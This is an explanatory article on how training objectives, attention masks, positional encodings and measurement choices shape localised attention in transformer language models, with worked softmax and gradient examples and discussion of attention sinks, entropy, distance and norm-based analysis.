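# How Training Objectives Shape Localised Attention in Transformer Language Models

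## What is localised attention, and what in training can shape it?

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence by repeatedly moving information between its positions. They move this information through attention. For each position in a text, the network computes weights that set how much to draw on each of the other positions, and it recomputes them for every input. In a trained model, these weights are often very uneven. Some components take nearly everything from a single token, some draw on the few words just before, and some average over hundreds of tokens. Localised attention refers to the uneven cases, where the weight is concentrated on few tokens, on nearby tokens, or on both.

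Training produces these patterns. The question is how much of the pattern comes from the training objective (what the model has to predict, at which positions and from which context) and how much from the other choices developers make. The answer helps determine whether developers can deliberately change the pattern by adding a term to the training loss, and whether a model with localised attention is easier to interpret.

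### From tokens to attention weights

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original design for machine translation, with 512 numbers in each vector and six layers in each stack. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. The layer adds the result of each step to the vector that entered that step, so a token's vector accumulates information about its surroundings as it passes through the stack. When reading attention patterns in the upper layers, it is easy to forget that the vector at the position of "mat" no longer stands for that word alone.

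The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel, eight per layer in the original design. From each token's vector, a head computes three shorter vectors with weights that it has learned. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives their usual reading: the query represents the information that a position needs, the key represents what a position has to offer, and the value holds the content that moves. The head then works in three steps. It scores every pair of positions by multiplying the query of position i with the key of position j, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions:

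score: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

attention weight: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

output: oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here dₖ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original design. Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V. Each attention weight aᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one query add up to 1.

If a query has three tokens in view with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Larger score differences concentrate attention, so doubling the scores to 4, 0 and 0 changes the weights to about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Only the differences matter, since scores of 5, 3 and 3 give the same weights as 2, 0 and 0, and no finite score makes a weight exactly zero. The weights also depend on the number of tokens in view. With one token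 at a score of 2 and ninety-nine others at 0, the leading token gets a weight of only about 0.07, and it would need a score of about 5.9 to get back to 0.79. To stay equally concentrated, a head therefore needs much larger score gaps in a long text than in a short one.

Dividing the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the query and key, also affects how localised attention is at the start of training. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. At a length of 64, the unscaled scores would typically differ by eight or more, and softmax would put almost all the weight on one token before the model had learned anything. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights make the gradients (the signals used to adjust the model) very small, and introduced the scaling to prevent this.

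### Nearby and concentrated attention

Concentrated attention puts most of its weight on a few tokens, wherever they stand. Nearby attention puts most of its weight on tokens close to the query, however many they are. Attention entropy puts a number on how far the weight spreads, and attention distance on how far back it reaches. A head can have either property without the other, as four invented heads show for a query at position 1,000:

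| Attention weights | Concentrated | Nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on token 999 | yes | yes |
| 0.95 on token 1 | yes | no |
| 0.02 on each of the 50 tokens before the query | no | yes |
| 0.001 on each of the first 1,000 tokens | no | no |

The last row is diffuse attention. A claim that a training method makes attention "more local" could mean a move towards the first, second or third row, and each would change what the head does in a different way.

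Several attention patterns recur so often in trained models that they have names. A previous-token head gives most of its weight to the token immediately before the query, so its attention is both nearby and concentrated. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that this head writes each token's information into the next position.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current context and raises the probability that the same token comes next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. An induction head relies on an earlier layer. In the two-layer model that Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues trained for *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the first layer attended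 to the previous position and copied information from it, and the second layer used that information to find the token to attend to.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention although it carries little relevant information. The name comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). In their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues stress that a token with high attention is a sink only if that attention is out of proportion to the token's content.

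The same model can show both nearby and concentrated attention, a few layers apart. Xiao and colleagues averaged the raw attention scores of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. Recent tokens scored higher in the first two layers, while the first token dominated in the layers above. Such short sentences are a limited test of distance, since no two tokens are more than 15 positions apart. Averaging also hides any head whose target moves from one sentence to the next, such as an induction head.

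### What the model has to predict

During pre-training, the long first phase of training on ordinary text, a language model learns by predicting tokens hidden from it. For each prediction, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over all predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.25 has a cross-entropy of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing evenly among four tokens. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (Artetxe, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports a perplexity of 22.23 for a next-token model with 125 million parameters and 11.44 for one with 6.7 billion. The paper excludes models trained only on masked tokens from that measurement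 because they never learn to predict the next token. Perplexity can therefore rank next-token models but is not enough by itself to rank training objectives.

The objectives differ in which tokens they hide from the model. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which describes Google's masked-token model, uses the example sentence "my dog is hairy".

Next-token prediction, also called causal language modelling, trains a model to predict every token after the first using only the tokens before it. In "my dog is hairy", the model predicts "dog" from "my", "is" from "my dog", and "hairy" from "my dog is". OpenAI trained its first GPT model, released in 2018, this way.

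Masked-token prediction hides some tokens and trains the model to restore them from the rest of the sentence, on both sides. For example, the model receives "my □ is hairy" and has to predict "dog". BERT picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged, so that the model cannot tell which of the ordinary-looking tokens it will have to predict. A passage of 512 tokens yields about 77 predictions, against 511 for next-token prediction. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of masking, in which everything to the right of each position is hidden.

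Masked diffusion also hides tokens and restores them, but the share of hidden tokens varies at random from one training example to the next. The model may receive "my dog □ hairy" in one example and "□ dog □ □" in another, and it predicts all the gaps from the visible tokens. Because it is trained at every level of masking, the model can generate text by starting with a row of gaps and filling them over several rounds, called denoising steps, in no fixed order. The visible context changes at every step, and attention can change with it, so *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of the masked diffusion model LLaDA-8B, defines a sink separately for each denoising step.

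### What changes along with the objective

Of the other factors, the attention mask is most closely tied to the training objective. It blocks connections between positions, whatever tokens they hold, whereas masked-token prediction hides tokens in the input. Next-token models use a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and the positions to its left. Vaswani and colleagues implement this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax. If the third token in the earlier example lies in the future, the scores of 2, 0 and 0 become 2, 0 and minus infinity. The attention weights then change from 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 to 0.88, 0.12 and 0, so attention becomes more concentrated even though no learned parameter has changed.

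Positional encoding represents word order in a transformer. Without it or a causal mask, a head could not tell the previous token from an identical token elsewhere, so a previous-token head could not exist. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves to the token vectors because they expected this form to make attending by relative position easy to learn. Another scheme, ALiBi, acts more directly by changing each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens. If it subtracts 1 per position and three tokens have equal learned scores, their weights are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, from the farthest token to the query's own position. This preference for nearby tokens comes from the encoding, not from a training objective. A designer can go further and restrict a layer to a fixed neighbourhood around each query, an option Vaswani and colleagues raised in 2017.

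The training data matter because attending to a distant token can lower the loss only if that token helps with the prediction. Devlin and colleagues used whole documents rather than a corpus of shuffled sentences to obtain long continuous passages. To save computation, they also trained BERT on sequences of 128 tokens for 90% of its steps, when no head could attend to a token more than 127 positions away.

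Attention also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Different sets of weights can give about equally good predictions while distributing attention differently, and the optimiser, its learning rate and the random starting point all affect which set training reaches. Regularisers are terms or rules that favour some of these solutions over others. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, including the query and key weights that determine the scores. Smaller scores alone would flatten attention, as in the softmax example, but reducing the loss may sharpen it.

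Comparing GPT with BERT changes many of these factors together. Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT so that the two could serve as a comparison, and they were candid about the differences that remained:

| | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | next token | masked tokens, plus judging whether one passage follows another |
| Attention mask | left context only | both directions |
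| Training text | books, 800 million words | the same books and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words |
| Batch size | 32,000 words | 128,000 words |
| Separator and classification markers | added at fine-tuning | present throughout pre-training |

The last row bears directly on attention because Su and colleagues list these markers among the sinks of BERT-type models. Someone who found heavy attention to separators in BERT and none in GPT might credit the masked-token objective, even though GPT's pre-training contained no separators to attend to. Devlin and colleagues ran experiments to isolate the causes of BERT's advantage, and they attribute most of it to the two prediction tasks and the two-sided context. However, their evidence consists of scores on language tasks, which are of little use for determining where the attention went.

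In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters on the same data, with the same architecture and nearly the same recipe. One model in each pair predicts masked tokens with two-sided attention, and the other predicts the next token with a causal mask. This removes the differences in data and size, but the objective and the attention mask still change together. They often do because next-token prediction practically requires a causal mask, since a model that could attend to the right could read the token it has to predict. Masked-token prediction doesn't need this restriction because the hidden token is absent from the input.

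Artetxe and colleagues distinguish bidirectional context, where a prediction may depend on words on both sides, from bidirectional attention, where positions may attend in both directions. To get bidirectional context without bidirectional attention, they move each hidden token to the end of the document and keep its original position number. "My □ is hairy" becomes "My is hairy □", with the gap still labelled as position two, so a model that attends only to the left can use "is" and "hairy" to restore "dog". Their 24 models include a masked-token model with one-sided attention and another with two-sided attention, which differ only in the attention mask. They also include a next-token model with the same one-sided attention. Comparing it with the one-sided masked-token model comes close to isolating the effect of the objective, although the next-token model learns from every token in the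 text and the masked-token model from about 15% of them.

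## How is localisation measured?

A next-token model with 12 layers of 12 heads computes 727,200 attention weights for a text of 100 tokens. That is too many to inspect individually, so researchers reduce them to a few summary measures. Some measure how concentrated the attention is, others measure how close the attended tokens are, and several also change with the length of the text. Whether one training objective makes attention more local than another therefore depends on which measure researchers choose.

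### Entropy, distance and local weight

Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of one query's weights:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

The entropy of a query's attention weights is 0 when one token gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n nats, when the query spreads its weight evenly over the n tokens in view. The exponential of the entropy gives a rough count of the tokens that share the attention, so 0 nats corresponds to one token and 2.08 nats to eight. Entropy doesn't depend on the tokens' positions, so shuffling the weights among them leaves it unchanged.

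Attention distance does use positions. It multiplies each weight by the number of positions between the query and the token that receives the weight:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ |i − j|

A simpler measure of nearness adds up the weight inside a local window. For a causal model and a window of w tokens, which includes the query's own token, this is

Lᵢ(w) = Σ aᵢⱼ over all j from i − w + 1 to i

*BOSCH* (2026), a method for selecting heads that can work with a short window, measures localisation for each head as a whole. It sorts all of a head's attention over a set of texts by distance and computes the share that falls inside the window.

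Three invented rows of attention weights show how the measures differ. In each row, the query is the eighth token, so under a causal mask it can attend to eight tokens, including itself. Row A gives 0.9 to the previous token and 0.05 each to the query's own token and the token two positions back. Row B gives 0.9 to the first token and 0.05 each to the query's own token and the previous one. Row C gives 0.125 to every token.

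Rows A and B both have an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.39 nats. The distance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.0 in row A and 0.9 × 7 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 6.35 in row B.

| | Row A: previous token | Row B: first token | Row C: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2.08 |
| Distance (positions) | 1.0 | 6.35 | 3.5 |
| Weight in a three-token window | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
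| Weight on the previous token | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weight on the first token | 0 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Tokens with non-zero weight | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Entropy cannot distinguish A, a previous-token pattern, from B, which looks like an attention sink. Distance separates them easily but can miss how concentrated the attention is. For example, a query that gives half its weight to the token three back and half to the token four back has a distance of 3.5, the same as the uniform row, even though it attends to only two tokens. A study therefore needs at least one measure of each kind. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), which examines image models, uses both for this reason.

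### From one query to a whole model

To describe a head, researchers average over many queries and texts. The previous-token score is the average weight that a head gives to the token immediately before the query. For a text of T tokens,

P = (1 / (T − 1)) Σᵢ aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁, for i from 2 to T

*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) classifies the 192 heads of a model with 114 million parameters using scores for previous-token attention, induction, first-token attention and a five-token window. The three highest previous-token scores were between 0.95 and 0.97 on 50 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of simple stories. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) extends the idea to a separate score for each distance from 0 to 3.

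A high previous-token score leaves open whether the head attends to that position whatever stands there or responds to the words. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, introduced attention variability to distinguish these cases. It compares each weight with the average weight between the same two positions across all texts:

V = Σ |aᵢⱼ − āᵢⱼ| / (2 Σ aᵢⱼ)

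Here āᵢⱼ is that average, and both sums run over all texts and pairs of positions. A value near 0 means that the head distributes its attention by position alone. One previous-token head in GPT-2 scored 0.004. It also matched grammatical relations between words better than any other head, with 42% of its attention on related pairs. It could do this without being sensitive to grammar because 42% of adjacent token pairs in the test sentences were grammatically related.

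For attention sinks, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, defined a rate in two steps. They first average the weight that a head gives to the first token over all T queries, then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold:

α₁ = (1 / T) Σᵢ aᵢ₁

sink rate = share of all heads with α₁ > 0.3

On ordinary text, 99.02% of the heads in the base version of Meta's Llama-3-8B each gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

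The last general measure counts attention edges:

E = number of combinations of layer, head, query i and token j with aᵢⱼ > 0

In an ordinary causal transformer, this count doesn't depend on what the model learned. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so each head has T(T + 1)/2 edges for a text of T tokens, or 36 for eight tokens. The zeros in rows A and B are idealised, and in a real softmax head all three rows would have eight non-zero weights. The count becomes useful when the model can set weights to exactly zero, or when a researcher discards all weights below a cut-off. Even then, every remaining edge counts equally, whether its weight is 0.001 or 0.9.

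Some studies need more specialised measures, such as symmetry and directionality scores for the query-key matrix or block fidelity for attention within marked blocks of text.

### Attention distance in GPT-2 and masked-token models

Vig and Belinkov made one of the early systematic measurements on GPT-2 small, a next-token model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 heads. They used 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, averaging 27.7 tokens. Before computing distances, they removed all attention to the first token of each sentence. That token received 57% of the attention on average and over 97% in some heads, and they regarded it as a default target for queries with no relevant token elsewhere.

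Removing the first token can reverse the description of a head. Row B concentrates its attention on the distant first token, and removing that token leaves equal weights on the query's own token and the previous one. Once these weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the distance falls from 6.35 to 0.5 and the entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.69 nats. Both descriptions are correct, but distances from studies that remove the first token are not comparable with distances from studies that keep it.

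With the first token removed, attention distance in GPT-2 was greatest in the deepest layers. Heads in the same layer still differed widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 positions. Distance and entropy had a moderate correlation of 0.61. This is partly expected, since a head that spreads its weight over all visible tokens also includes distant ones. Many heads in the first two layers had high entropy, which Vig and Belinkov suggest is why distances there exceeded those in the next three layers.

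Head 1 in layer 5 (counting from 0) broke the pattern, with the longest mean distance of any head, 14.2 positions, but one of the lowest entropies, 0.41. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 28-token sentence would have a mean distance of less than 7. The layer 5 head attended to individual words in repeated phrases, which were often far apart. This resembles the behaviour of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described three years later. Any study that used low entropy as evidence of nearby attention would have wrongly classified this head as local.

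Vig and Belinkov also concluded that the structure of attention is closely tied to the training objective. They found one head that linked acronyms to the phrases they stand for, apparently attending to the part of the phrase that would help the model predict the next piece of the acronym. Another linked commas to the preceding place names, which would help the model predict the state or country that often follows. These examples fit next-token prediction well, but without a comparable model trained on another objective, they cannot show that the objective was responsible. Masked-token training might also reward a link between an acronym and its phrase.

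Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, measured distance in masked-token models. They generated 10 million sentences from a probabilistic grammar of English, used them to train models similar to BERT, and then compared models with 3, 6 and 12 layers. For each head, they averaged the attention distance over all positions in a sentence and then over all sentences:

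average attended distance = (1 / T) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ |i − j|

In all three models, several first-layer heads had an average distance of less than 3. Distances generally increased with depth, exceeding 12 for some heads in later layers. The results were nearly the same when Zhao and colleagues tested the models on real sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English text.

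The distances above 12 are hard to interpret. The synthetic sentences had about 24 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a head would score 12 if every token split its attention equally between the first and last tokens. A long distance could therefore come from links between distant parts of a sentence or attention to its boundaries. Vig and Belinkov's filter would have removed half of that boundary attention.

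In both studies, distance increased with depth, but their numbers can't be used to compare the two objectives. The studies differ in filtering, and their models use different attention masks, which also affect distance. In a sentence of 24 tokens, a head with uniform attention has an average distance of 5.75 under a causal mask and about 8 with two-sided attention. Masked-token models would therefore appear to have more distant attention even if neither model had learned anything. A fair comparison would divide each measured distance by the value for uniform attention under the same mask.

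### The effect of text length

Most of these measures change with the number of tokens in view, so a difference between two models may only reflect the lengths of their input texts. For example, the maximum entropy is 2.08 nats for 8 tokens and 6.91 for 1,000. A common correction divides the entropy by this maximum, which puts every value between 0 and 1 but is misleading for heads that always attend to the same number of tokens. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the last five tokens has an entropy of 1.61 nats at any length. Its normalised entropy is 0.77 with 8 tokens in view and 0.23 with 1,000, so the head seems to become more concentrated although its behaviour stays the same.

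The choice between raw and normalised entropy can reverse a result. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, divided tokens into groups with low and high attention entropy. With normalised entropy, the low-entropy tokens had slightly longer attention distances and less weight in the local window. With raw entropy, the high-entropy tokens had much longer attention distances. This gap shrank considerably when the analysis covered only the first 512 tokens of each response, which suggests that part of it came from context length. Later tokens have more text to attend to, which tends to raise both their raw entropy and their attention distance. The paper therefore warns against using entropy as a direct measure of locality.

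Entropy values depend on whether a study sums them over queries. *Deconstructing Attention* defines entropy as a sum over a head's entire attention matrix, whereas Vig and Belinkov define it for one query. For a text of 100 tokens, the sum is 100 times the average per query.

Attention distance grows with length as well, especially in heads with a sink. If a query at position 1,000 gave 0.9 to the first token and divided the rest as in row B, its distance would be about 899 instead of 6.35. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which studies models that apply the same layers repeatedly, corrects for this by dividing the distance by the number of tokens in view. For local attention, it uses the weight on the current token and the four before it, divided by the weight that uniform attention would give them:

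local enrichment = (n / 5) × weight on the last five tokens

Enrichment is 1 for uniform attention and can rise as high as n / 5. A head with high enrichment can still place much of its attention elsewhere. Two heads in the study had an enrichment of about 13, yet only 52% to 53% of their attention fell in the more recent half of the context.

Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, and more steeply at higher thresholds, so they fixed the length at 64 tokens for their comparisons. Very short texts are unsuitable because even a head with uniform attention can count as having a sink. Under a causal mask, such a head gives the first token all of the first query's attention, half of the second's, a third of the third's, and so on. These weights average 0.34 over 8 tokens, which would count as a sink, but only 0.07 over 64 tokens.

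In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report sink mass, the average attention weight that queries from the second onwards place on the first token. In their small softmax model, it fell from 0.316 at 96 tokens to 0.126 at 768. They argue that the sink nevertheless became stronger relative to an even share of 1/T, where T is the number of tokens, rising from about 30 to 97 times that share. This overstates the effect because 1/T is the even share only for the last query, and earlier queries can attend to fewer tokens. Averaged over all the queries measured, the even share is about 0.044 at 96 tokens and 0.008 at 768. The ratio then still rises, but only from about 7 to about 16.

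### Averages and thresholds

A single number for a whole layer or model can hide heads that behave in opposite ways. Suppose a layer has two heads, one with the previous-token weights of row A and one with the first-token weights of row B. Their mean distance is 3.68, almost the same as the 3.5 of a layer in which both heads are uniform. Their mean entropy is 0.39 nats, well below the uniform value, if the researcher computes each head's entropy before averaging, but 0.95 nats if the researcher averages the weights first. The distribution of scores across heads and queries is therefore more informative than their mean.

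Using more measures does not necessarily provide more evidence. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* describes every head with eight numbers but finds that they vary along only about two independent directions. For example, a head with a strong sink puts a high weight on the first token, which also gives it a long attention distance and little weight in the recent half of the context. Agreement among these three measures would therefore count as roughly one piece of evidence.

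A threshold can turn a small difference in attention into a large difference in sink rate. With a threshold of 0.3, the rate would be 0% if every head in a model gave the first token 0.29 of its attention, and 100% if every head gave it 0.31. Gu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it was reasonably strict and not too sensitive to text length, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. Reporting the average first-token weight beside the sink rate would show whether a large change in the rate came from a small shift across the threshold.

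How studies label heads also depends on the cut-offs they use. S and colleagues report five induction heads, all in the same layer, with induction scores from 0.19 to 0.25, far below the 0.95 or more of the best previous-token heads. With a cut-off of 0.3, they would have found no induction heads.

Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Rizwan and colleagues trained the same model three times from different random starting points and obtained sink masses of 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. Their models had only about a million parameters, and larger ones may vary less between runs. Still, a researcher who compares two objectives using one model each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the objective.

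### Large weights on small vectors

All the measures so far treat an attention weight as the amount of information that a token contributes. The output of a head also depends on the value vectors that the weights multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output as a sum of transformed vectors:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Norm-based analysis replaces the weight aᵢⱼ with ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after the head's output weights have transformed it. This norm is the length of the vector that token j adds to the head's output. If the first token in row B has a transformed vector of length 0.1 and the other tokens have vectors of length 1, the three contributions are 0.09, 0.05 and 0.05. The first token's share falls from 90% to 47%, and a distance calculated from these shares falls from 6.35 to about 3.6.

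Kobayashi and colleagues applied the analysis to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator and classification markers, commas and full stops received large attention weights, as earlier studies had found, but generally contributed little to the output. Heads that gave separators more attention tended to receive shorter transformed vectors from them, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between attention weight and vector length. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also reduced the contribution of frequent words mainly by shortening their vectors, with little systematic change in their attention weights.

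Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3-8B, a next-token model, where the first token had much shorter value vectors than other tokens. In both masked-token and next-token models, a map of attention weights can therefore suggest a strong long-distance connection that carries little information. Vig and Belinkov dealt with this problem more crudely by removing the first token, which treats its contribution as exactly zero.

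Vector lengths can also mislead, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may make little use of what a head has added. Norm-based analysis describes what enters a head's output better than attention weights do, but it does not show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

### Moving the relevant fact

A behavioural test measures how far back a model can use information, without looking at its attention. The researcher places a fact in a long text, asks about it at the end, and repeats the test with the fact at different distances from the question. If accuracy falls as the distance grows, the model's use of context is local in practice.

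The result can differ from what the attention weights suggest because information can travel through several layers. If every head attends only to its own token and the four before it, every attention distance is short, but twelve layers can move information by up to 48 positions, four per layer. Conversely, a model full of sinks has long attention distances even if it cannot retrieve anything from the beginning of the text. Averages are also a poor measure because a single head that finds the right token may be enough to answer the question.

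Rizwan and colleagues used both types of measurement on the same models. They hid a key and its value among filler tokens, added three other pairs as distractors, and asked for the value that belonged to the key. Guessing among all possible values would succeed 8.3% of the time, and choosing any value present in the text would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers trained the models on texts of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768. One model used ordinary softmax attention, and another added a gate that could reduce the output of each head. At 768 tokens, the results were:

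| | Ordinary attention | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sink mass | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Recall, fact in the first quarter | 20.6% | 35.7% |
| Recall, second quarter | 22.3% | 25.7% |
| Recall, third quarter | 28.2% | 29.8% |
| Recall, last quarter | 35.8% | 35.9% |

Rizwan and colleagues conclude that sink mass and the effect of position are separate. They note that the gated model had the lower sink mass but a steeper rise in recall, from about 22% in the first tenth of the text to about 50% in the last, compared with 21% to 42% for the ordinary model. The quarters in the table show the opposite pattern, with the ordinary model gaining 15.2 points between the first and last quarter and the gated model gaining 0.2. With 96 trials for each position, each recall figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and many are close to the 25% that a model could reach without using the key. The results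 are therefore weak evidence for or against a link between sinks and recall.

Comparing only the two ends of the text is not enough. The gated model gained 0.2 points between them, but its recall dipped by about 10 points in the second quarter. At the training length of 96 tokens, the ordinary model's recall was 10.9 points higher at the beginning of the text than at the end, although this difference varied by 16.5 points between training runs. The better recall of recent facts at 768 tokens may therefore result from testing the model on texts eight times as long as its training texts. To find out whether a training objective makes a model's use of context more local, researchers would need to run the test within the training length, on models that reliably solve the task when the fact is close.

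## Why does training concentrate attention or spread it?

Training changes attention weights only indirectly, by updating a head's query and key weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to a single attention score shows which tokens gain attention in one training step, and it has the same form for every training objective.

### The gradient of an attention score

Take one query in one head, with attention weights aⱼ, value vectors vⱼ and output o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to o. A small increase in aⱼ alone would change the loss by g · vⱼ times that increase, so a natural measure of how useful token j is to the prediction is

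uⱼ = −g · vⱼ

Softmax can't raise one weight alone, because the weights have to add up to 1. When the score sⱼ rises, aⱼ grows at the rate aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) and every other weight aₘ shrinks at the rate aₘaⱼ. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

∂L/∂sⱼ = −aⱼ (uⱼ − ū), where ū = Σₘ aₘuₘ

Gradient descent with learning rate η moves against the gradient:

change in sⱼ = η aⱼ (uⱼ − ū)

A token's score therefore rises when the token is more useful than the current attention-weighted average and falls when it is less useful, even if it is still helpful. The factor aⱼ also slows learning for tokens that get little attention, however useful they are.

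The training objective affects this formula only through g, and the attention mask affects it only by determining which tokens are in the sum. Position doesn't appear in the formula. A nearby token gains attention if it is more useful than average, and gains it faster if a positional encoding has already given it a larger weight. In a real model, the query and key weights that produce the scores are shared across all positions and texts, so raising one score changes many others. The value vectors also change at the same time.

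### Three updates by hand

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, A, B and C, and the model must choose between two continuations. For simplicity, each value vⱼ is a single number (2 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C), and the output o is the log-odds of the correct continuation. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵒ), and uⱼ = vⱼ / (1 + eᵒ). All scores start at 0, and the learning rate is 5.

| Update | Scores of A, B, C | Attention weights | Output | Loss | Entropy (nats) |
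|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.19, −0.94 | 0.57, 0.32, 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.13, 0.07, −1.19 | 0.69, 0.24, 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.39, −0.05, −1.35 | 0.77, 0.18, 0.05 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

B's score rises at first because its value of 1 is above the starting average of 0.67. After one update the average has risen to 1.36, so B's score starts to fall, although B still supports the correct continuation. With more training, the average approaches 2 without reaching it, since softmax can't give A all the weight. A's score keeps growing, but in smaller and smaller steps.

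The same loss can also spread attention when the data changes. In real text, the same words often have several plausible continuations. Suppose that, from the fourth update on, the favoured continuation is correct in only 75% of cases. The model now gives it a probability of 84%, which is too high, so the averaged gradient changes sign. A's score falls by 0.12, the scores of B and C rise by 0.06 each, and A's weight drops from 0.77 to 0.74. The scores stop changing once the output reaches ln 3, or about 1.10, where the model's probability is exactly 75%. Many different attention patterns give that output.

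### Max-margin token selection

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, worked out where this process leads if it runs indefinitely. Their model has a single adjustable query vector p, which scores every token by its key, and a vector v that turns the weighted average of the tokens into a prediction of a label, Y = 1 or Y = −1. They rank each token x by

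γ = Y · (v · x)

This plays the same role as the values 2, 1 and −1 in the example. The token with the highest γ would give the lowest loss if it received all the attention.

Once p scores that token above the others, making p longer widens every score gap and lowers the loss further. The length of p therefore grows without limit, and the remaining question is which direction it takes. The answer comes from a hard-margin support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible gap. For a chosen token with key k*, it looks for

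the shortest p such that p · (k* − kₜ) ≥ 1 for every other token t

One of the paper's illustrations places the best token's key at (−0.1, 1) and the others at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The solution is roughly p = (−0.10, 0.99), which scores the best token 1 point above the token at (0, 0) and 1.1 above the token at (1, 0). With p at that length, the best token gets a weight of 0.59. Making p five times longer without changing its direction raises the weight to 0.99.

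Tarzanagh and colleagues' proof that gradient descent converges to the globally best direction covers only a single training example in which all tokens except the best one are equally useful. With more varied tokens, they prove that p converges to a locally best direction if it starts out long enough and close enough to that direction. The selected token is then more useful than the tokens closest to it in score, but a more useful token may exist elsewhere in the text. They prove a stronger result for the regularisation path, the sequence of best solutions as the permitted length of p increases. These solutions approach the globally best direction, but gradient descent may not find them.

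The proofs cover any smooth loss that always falls as the prediction improves. Tarzanagh and colleagues attribute the max-margin behaviour to the exponential in softmax rather than to the choice of loss, so concentration in this model is largely independent of the objective. The loss does affect which examples dominate early on. If two examples have best tokens with γ of 1 and 4, the second pushes p four times as hard as the first under a loss of −x. Under the logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), the first pushes almost four times as hard as the second, because the model already predicts the second one well.

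This theory does not cover ambiguous text. If the same input sometimes has the label 1 and sometimes −1, no single token can be best for both, and p has no direction that separates the right token in every example. The gradient-descent results also require v to be fixed. When v and p train together, the results again concern only the regularisation path, and attention selects the token that leaves the widest gap between the two labels.

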